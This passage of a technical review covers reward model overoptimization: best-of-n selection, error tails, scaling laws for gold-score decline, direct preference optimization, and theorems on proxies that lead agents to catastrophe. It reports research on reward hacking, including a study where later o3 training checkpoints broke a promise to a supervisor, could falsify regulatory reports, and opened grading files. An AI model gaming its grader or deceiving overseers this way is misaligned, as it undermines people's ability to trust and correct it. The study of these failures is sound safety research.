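Independence is a demanding assumption, and errors that average zero at every true value are not an adequate substitute. Suppose true values are standard normal and every output has an independent normal error with a variance of 4. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass grows without limit. Now remove the error from every output whose true value is above 1 or below −1. The remaining errors still average zero at every true value, but the average true value of the selected outputs now approaches 1 and stays there. Removing errors from the best outputs made selection worse, because those outputs can no longer compete with mediocre ones that are lucky. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, state the limit as 0. It is 1 because outputs worth nearly 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass, an advantage that increases with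 the threshold.)

The outcome is worse if bad outputs have the largest errors. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true value, best-of-n eventually selects outputs at the true value where the spread is widest. If that value is below average, best-of-n does worse than choosing at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to problems with right and wrong answers. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A higher mean matters most when n is small, and a larger standard deviation matters most when n is large. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest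 wrong score catches up with the highest right one at about

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

which is 7 in this case. If the means differed by 2 instead of 1, it would be about 3,000.

One study tested six highly ranked reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Light tails alone therefore provide little reassurance, because overoptimization can occur even if every score distribution is normal.

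### What the measurements show about tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring one was about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. Using it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average reward and result in a KL divergence of 13.35.

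These results suggest that the two models' errors were light-tailed too, but they don't show whether the same will be true of later models. Kwa and colleagues point out that they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and that future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails. They also think errors probably depend on true value in practice, which would explain why other researchers have seen overoptimization with similar reward models.

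A sample also provides little information about events rarer than those it contains. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the result of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true values. If the fault affects the top 0.01% of scores, this limit is 1% of the range for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-10,000.

Estimates of how heavy a tail is can also mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores, not reward models. Adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to change the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Several models' scores also appeared strongly heavy-tailed until Zhou accounted for their upper limit of 1. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail distribution or check whether their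 estimates were stable.

More recent work has not found that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who had to create heavy tails artificially, write that widely used open models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) recommends more cautious selection when tails are heavy, but it defines a heavy tail differently, as many responses scoring close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

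Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, to see whether high-scoring responses were correct. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving the same programming task, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, it fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points in total. Such failures were rare, but the test could not detect any that begin above n = 32.

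### Mistakes among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the ranking a reward model's mistakes do the most damage. It assumes that true values under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy assigns the same set of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. The exp(βU) rule weights a response with score u in proportion to exp(βu). At β = 10, a response at the top of the proxy's ranking gets 148 times as much weight as one in the middle. The KL divergence depends only on β, so proxies with different mistakes are easy to compare.

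The table shows the results of their formula for two proxies, one that reverses the order of the best half of responses and one that reverses the order of the worst half. The win rate is the chance that a response from the optimized policy is better than one from the base policy.

| β | KL divergence | Win rate, correct proxy | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
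| 2 | 0.15 | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 2.91 | 98% | 52% | 98% |

If the proxy reverses the order of the best half of responses, the win rate peaks at 63% and then falls back toward 50%. The same mistake in the worst half hardly matters beyond β = 5, because the policy has almost stopped producing those responses.

In this comparison, a bad response never gets a top score. When a proxy gives its highest score to a terrible response, as with action C, the error is at the top of the proxy's ranking, even though the response belongs at the bottom. A reward model therefore has to be accurate about the responses it scores highly, whether or not they are good.

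### Better rubrics for strong responses

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which criteria a response met. To improve a rubric, they gave GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to add or revise criteria to tell them apart. In one medical example, two strong answers tied at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

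They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" responses used for revision came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The "great" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from 16 leading models. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the rubric scores ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1 did, with ties counted as wrong.

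| Responses used to revise the rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

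The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on strong responses and less accurate on weak ones, yet training went better. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the diverse pairs gave better results despite slightly lower accuracy on strong responses. During longer training, performance with the initial rubrics peaked early and fell quickly. The rubrics based on four diverse pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

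GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the gain could reflect its preferences. The scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert criteria, make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. Strong examples alone were not enough. A conventional reward model trained on comparisons of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses led to a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% for one trained on the base model's responses.

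### Average accuracy and accuracy at the top

People often judge a reward model by its accuracy at picking the better of two responses. By that measure, the two faulty proxies in the win-rate table are equally good. Each gets a pair wrong only if both responses are in the reversed half, so each is right 75% of the time.

A proxy with higher average accuracy can even produce a worse policy. Reversing the order of only the best 10% of responses leaves a proxy 99% accurate, while reversing the order of the other 90% leaves it 19% accurate. At β = 50, the 99% accurate proxy gives a win rate of 92% and the 19% accurate one gives 97%. With weaker optimization, at β = 10, the 99% accurate proxy gives 89% and the other gives 64%. Where in the ranking accuracy matters most therefore depends on how strongly the policy is optimized.

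Real reward models are seldom this lopsided. In Gui and colleagues' data, average ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on n would help almost as well as a measure based only on the highest-scoring responses (0.97 versus 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without knowing which answers are correct, did worse than chance at 0.36. Average accuracy is thus a useful first check for the models and values of n they tested, but it can't rule out a fault confined to the top of the ranking.

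An ordinary test set contains little evidence about such a fault. With best-of-64, nearly half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores, but only one random pair in 10,000 has both responses in that range. It is more efficient to score many responses from the policy and have people or automatic tests check the highest-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues used correctness labels for half of the prompts to choose a limit on n, then tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, compared with always using n = 32, in the six combinations where top-scoring responses were worse than average, and by 0.9 points across all 65. A softer selection rule that sometimes passes over the highest-scoring response did about as well.

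## What happens when language models are optimized against reward models

In theory, optimizing against an imperfect score can raise the true value, lower it, or raise it and then lower it. To find out which happens with language models, researchers have to measure the true value repeatedly, and paying people to compare that many responses is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. Most later experiments use the same design.

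### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" model as the true value. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They used best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, and also reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimization.

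This design gives researchers as many true scores as they want. It also isolates one cause, because any gap between the two scores comes from the proxy's failure to learn how the gold model scores answers. But it can't show whether the gold model rewards the right things. For example, one test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95, and the gold score also rose, from 0.48 to 0.55, even though the second answer was worse.

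Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to make similar mistakes and that the labels can differ from what people want. Their experiment doesn't measure any harm from errors the gold model shares with the proxy.

### Two curves for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score after optimization closely followed

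best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α makes the score rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it level off and fall sooner.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the score is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. Ten draws give a score of 0.90. With 60,000 draws the score is 1.16, only slightly below the peak, and it would take about 200 billion draws to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n overoptimizes slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

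For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (The formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where it gives an infinite slope.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Halving β doubles both the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs. Because distance is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence can then grow four times as large before the gold score starts to fall.

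More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is limited evidence against the idea that a more capable system necessarily exploits a given reward model faster, since the comparison involved only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

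If gold scores are normally distributed, their fall means that the proxy's errors are not just independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

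### KL budgets and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with the usual KL penalty at several strengths, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but an unpenalized policy had the same gold score when it passed that distance. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalized policy also had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

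If the result holds, a KL penalty is useful only when it stops the policy near the peak in gold score, and neither the proxy score nor the KL divergence shows where that peak is. A KL budget tuned for one method also doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when measured by how far the proxy score had risen, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold score.

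Collecting new comparisons during training might move the peak instead of just stopping at it. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of the new labels, which is about 1.39βd for four stages. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it. It must fail for large k, because each stage then covers a very short distance, where the formula is wrong.

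### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/c), where c is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

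reward = c × log(new probability / base probability) + a constant for the prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO. Models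 with loose KL limits often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data.

The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right. GPT-4's judgments also have their own biases, so these results have the same limitation as those from a gold model.

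Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied rewards on human comparisons was almost unrelated to the quality of the models' summaries, so it gives little help in deciding when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that leaves too much undetermined. The objective compares the probabilities of recorded responses, but the language model can also shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

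### How much optimization the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. The policy leaves some of the information in the data unused until K reaches log M, after which further optimization has no more information to use.

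Their theory assumes a large set of possible responses whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt help with others. The base policy chooses without knowing anything about the true values. The theorem states that no policy can gain more than

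σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain uses the KL budget, K. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits t times the gain to K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (value − mean)) under the base policy. If the values are normally distributed, this logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this expression gives a bound of σ√(2K).

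The second bound comes from the limited amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can choose the best suitable response in the data. The highest of 2pM normal values exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), by the same argument that limits the size of the optimizer's curse.

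Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain of this order. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the responses. The policy draws about exp(K) of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. This works even with noisy labels, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

The table shows what the law implies if K is always large enough and p is 1.

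| Comparisons M | log M | √(log M) | Extra gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 4.01 | 8% |

Ten times more data thus increases the gain by 8% to 15%. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. If K stays at 6.9, the extra data does not increase the gain.

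To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.3, and proxies from another family, Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached with any number of responses.

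For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits rule out fast growth but don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Under either form, adding a comparison raises the peak far less when the dataset is already large. The fitted lines had a constant term, so the percentages in the table follow from the theory and are not measurements.

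Because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold scores, the results show what an optimizer could achieve if it stopped at exactly the right point. They tested only the dependence on M and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Using a proxy from a different family may reduce the errors it shares with the gold model, but the gold model's mistakes still count as true value.

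Under the theory's stopping rule, the KL budget K grows in step with log(pM). Ten times more data justifies raising K by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. The theory gives less guidance on the initial budget. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the upper bound stops growing at a KL divergence of 7.6, or about 5,400 draws, but the guaranteed gain stops growing at 2.65, or about 37 draws. It is also hard to measure p in practice.

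The theorem also doesn't imply that the true value will fall after that point. Its proxy is the posterior mean, which is correct on average given the data, so a larger budget can't reduce the expected true value. That value can fall only if the proxy makes mistakes that a correct posterior would not, as trained reward models evidently do.

### Why more draws can make best-of-n worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model's errors as given and study how much they can worsen best-of-n's performance. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error over the base policy's responses to a prompt.

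Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so it returns any given response at most n times as often as the base policy does. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on the base policy's responses, it is therefore at most nε² on the chosen responses, and the average absolute error is at most ε√n. The factor n limits how badly the base policy's data can cover the new policy, as the concentrability coefficient does in planning over many steps, and this limit loosens as n grows.

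Too few draws cause a different problem, because none of them may be good. How many are needed depends on coverage, here defined as the average, over the responses of a better policy, of that policy's probability divided by the base policy's. If the better policy always gives one particular response and the base policy gives it 10% of the time, the coverage coefficient C is 10. Apart from constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret compared with the better policy is at most

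C/n + ε√n.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.67 for 16 draws, 0.19 for about 160 and 1.0 for 10,000. The last figure is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that the second term describes a loss that can occur. For any n above a small minimum, best-of-n loses about ε√n on some problems. They also prove that even with the best n, the regret can be of order ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 may cut the regret by a factor of only 100. No method that relies on the same samples and scores can guarantee a regret below √C × ε/4, but this limit is proportional to ε rather than ε^(2/3). Best-of-n comes close to it only under a stricter coverage condition, which requires that no single response be much more likely under the better policy than under the base policy.

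Their alternative separates the number of draws from the strength of the selection:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them. Call a response's score u.
2. Find the cutoff z at which the average of max(0, (u − z)/c) over these responses equals 1. The constant c sets how cautious the method is.
3. Go through a set of draws and accept each one with a probability proportional to max(0, (u − z)/c). Return the first one accepted.

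A response's weight thus grows linearly with its score, whereas under the usual KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the earlier example, actions A, B and C had base-policy shares of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% and scores of 10, 12 and 13, but C's true value was −100. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy picks C 98% of the time. With c = 0.1, the new method picks C 1.2% of the time, and the average true value is 10.7. With c = 1, the figures are 0.3% and 11.7. These figures would stay the same even with unlimited draws, whereas best-of-1,000 gives an average true value of about −59. The problem returns when c is much smaller. At c = 0.01, the method picks C 10% of the time, and the average true value drops to 0.6.

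Up to a constant factor, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

√C × ε + cC + ε²/c.

If c = ε/√C, the total is of order √C × ε, which matches the lower limit for any method. Choosing the best c requires knowing ε and C. The bound still holds as n grows, although performance that starts out better than the bound can get worse. The method is a form of pessimism because it penalizes a policy for giving a few responses far more weight than the base policy did, and the data constrain errors on those responses least.

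Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers, so they could measure true value as correctness, without a gold model. In one test, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school math problems. With 8,192 draws and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced its accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, with a gain of 13.1% against 12.4%. On harder math problems with the same reward model, the pessimistic method was ahead, 26.7% to 21.7%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because c was tuned and n was not. Huang and colleagues add that the two kinds of coverage coincide when answers are simply right or wrong, so in theory a well-tuned best-of-n should do nearly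 as well.

### The shape of the curve and the choice of n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true value can change as n grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The rise and then fall is only one of these possibilities, although the paper calls it "inevitable".

Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true value is too strong. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Best-of-n then has an average true value of 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which peaks at 0.93 with six draws and falls to 0.37 with 100. If the top 0.01% of responses are also worth 1, the curve turns a second time, and the average rises from about 0.10 with 1,000 draws to nearly 1 with 100,000.

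The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average true value changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. Many reward models may meet this condition, but checking it requires true scores from the very top of the ranking. If the condition fails, the true value of the selected output may rise again with more draws after a decline, and a later peak may be higher than the first.

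When there is a single peak, its location follows from calculus. Let u be a response's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let v(u) be the average true value there. Best-of-n selects position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative of the average true value to zero gives

∫ v(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, for u from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues solve this numerically with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of responses, but no access to the language model. In the example with the worthless top 1%, the solution is 6.2, which rounds to six draws.

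The algorithm can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with a probability that grows exponentially with its proxy score. At the best setting, the covariance between true value and proxy score among the selected responses is zero, which is also the condition at the peak when a policy moves gradually away from the base policy. Softer selection lets a system draw many responses without always taking the one with the highest proxy score.

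In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more draws, well-tuned soft selection had a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. When overoptimization occurred, they found the best setting by tuning. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the gold model, it was best not to optimize at all.

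All this shifts the difficulty from obtaining an accurate reward model to obtaining a sample of true scores. If another model supplies those scores, HedgeTune finds the best n according to that model. In the riddle example, HedgeTune would have had no basis for favoring the sponge over the pothole.

### Training that makes a model more responsive to its grader

In all these experiments, optimization favors whatever scores well, even if the policy has no concept of a reward model. Newer language models have learned that developers train and test them, and may reason about how their answers will be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training makes a model more inclined to act on its beliefs about how its answers will be graded, a tendency they call reward-seeking. A grader here is any automated process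 that scores the model's outputs, such as a set of tests for code.

Behavior alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that pursues a high score and one that tries to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Stating in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't settle the question either, since the model may treat the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead used further training to teach the model what the grader rewards. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents stating, for example, that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two styles swapped. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users'.

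The method was first checked on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in nearly every case, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

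In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the change did not happen because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer.

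These results are only indirect evidence on whether training pushes a model toward a grader's errors. The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions, and was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It was pursuing approval, which leads to errors only where the grader approves of the wrong thing. The documents also told the model what the grader rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have discovered a flaw in the grader by itself.

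There is some evidence that these models look for such information. Early and late checkpoints both searched for or opened grading files, in up to a third of runs on some tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

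A model that uses knowledge of its grader could find errors that blind selection almost never would. If the base policy produces a certain exploit once in a billion responses, best-of-60,000 has a 0.006% chance of including it. A model that works out that the exploit would score well can produce it on the first try. The original gold score curves describe policies that found high scores through sampling and gradual training, so they may not predict when such a model's gold score would start to fall.

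Gold models would be a weak check on a language model that pursues what graders in general tend to approve of. Such a model may score well with both the gold model and the proxy for the same wrong reason, and the gold score would then keep rising.

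## When a wrong value estimate leads to catastrophe

A greedy choice can lead to disappointment, and even large regret, without doing harm. Bounds on a greedy policy's loss don't show whether it does harm, because they compare the policy with the best one, not with what would have happened without the agent. A catastrophe requires a terrible option that the agent can bring about, an estimate that ranks this option above every harmless one, and a failure by people to stop the agent in time. In the example with actions A, B and C, these conditions were true by assumption. Several theoretical models try to derive them from more general assumptions.

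### Draining what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the model described earlier, in which a proxy omits some of the things people value. It assumes that the system pursues a fixed proxy until the score can go no higher. Under the paper's Compactness condition, this can push true value below any given level if one omitted feature can fall low enough.

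In the earlier example, where the true value is x + y and the proxy is x, the loss of true value depends heavily on that minimum. When y could not go below 0, the true value fell from 6 to about 4.25. If y can fall to −100, the true value ends at about −96, while the proxy ends only 0.07 higher than before.

The paper's own example is harmful but hardly catastrophic. A recommendation system's true value is the sum of its ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the two features the designers measure. If the measured features start at 2 each and the unmeasured ones at 6 each, the total is 16. Maximizing the proxy raises the measured features to about 7.07 each and cuts the unmeasured ones to 0, so the total falls to 14.1. The unmeasured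 features stop at 0 because the limit applies to squares, so a negative amount of diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them. A catastrophe under the theorem requires that something people value can become drastically worse, and that the proxy always gains at least a little when it does.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth objected that this model covers only proxies with missing features. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore study proxies that include every feature but weigh them differently. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values meals highly enough relative to satisfaction, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. They prove that such a proxy can push true value down to a given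 level exactly when some efficient outcome is that bad. (An outcome is efficient if no feature can increase without another decreasing.)

They also ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst case. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If a proxy is right about the first three but values the crash at 1, an agent that maximizes the proxy will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough to cause a crash. When outcomes vary continuously, a proxy can be arbitrarily accurate almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike in value at the worst outcome.

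These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a spike at the single worst outcome is not a natural mistake, and that estimating its probability would require a theory of which proxies training tends to find.

### Optimizing an arbitrary goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue for a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). In their model, almost any fixed goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information.

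In the model, each possible outcome is a whole course of events. For a coding agent, an outcome might include every prompt, test log and piece of data it will ever see. The designer has a true reward for each outcome, between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a proxy reward that also depends only on the outcome. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

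Two reference values define catastrophe. The contemporary value is the average true reward of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained neural network is an example of such a policy. A robot controlled by one would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the true reward that results when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward function chosen without that information. If such functions lead to different results, the primordial value is the best of them. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function over camera images might rearrange the world to produce whichever images scored highest.

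Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value, and call any average performance below that threshold catastrophic.

### How much information safety would take

Let T be the safety threshold, and let m be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed. The main theorem states that if the agent's average true reward is at least T, the proxy must contain at least

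(1/a) × [T log(T/m) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − m))]

bits of information about the true reward, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and m.

If T is 0.5 and m is 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one in a million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained their largest reward models on 90,000 comparisons.

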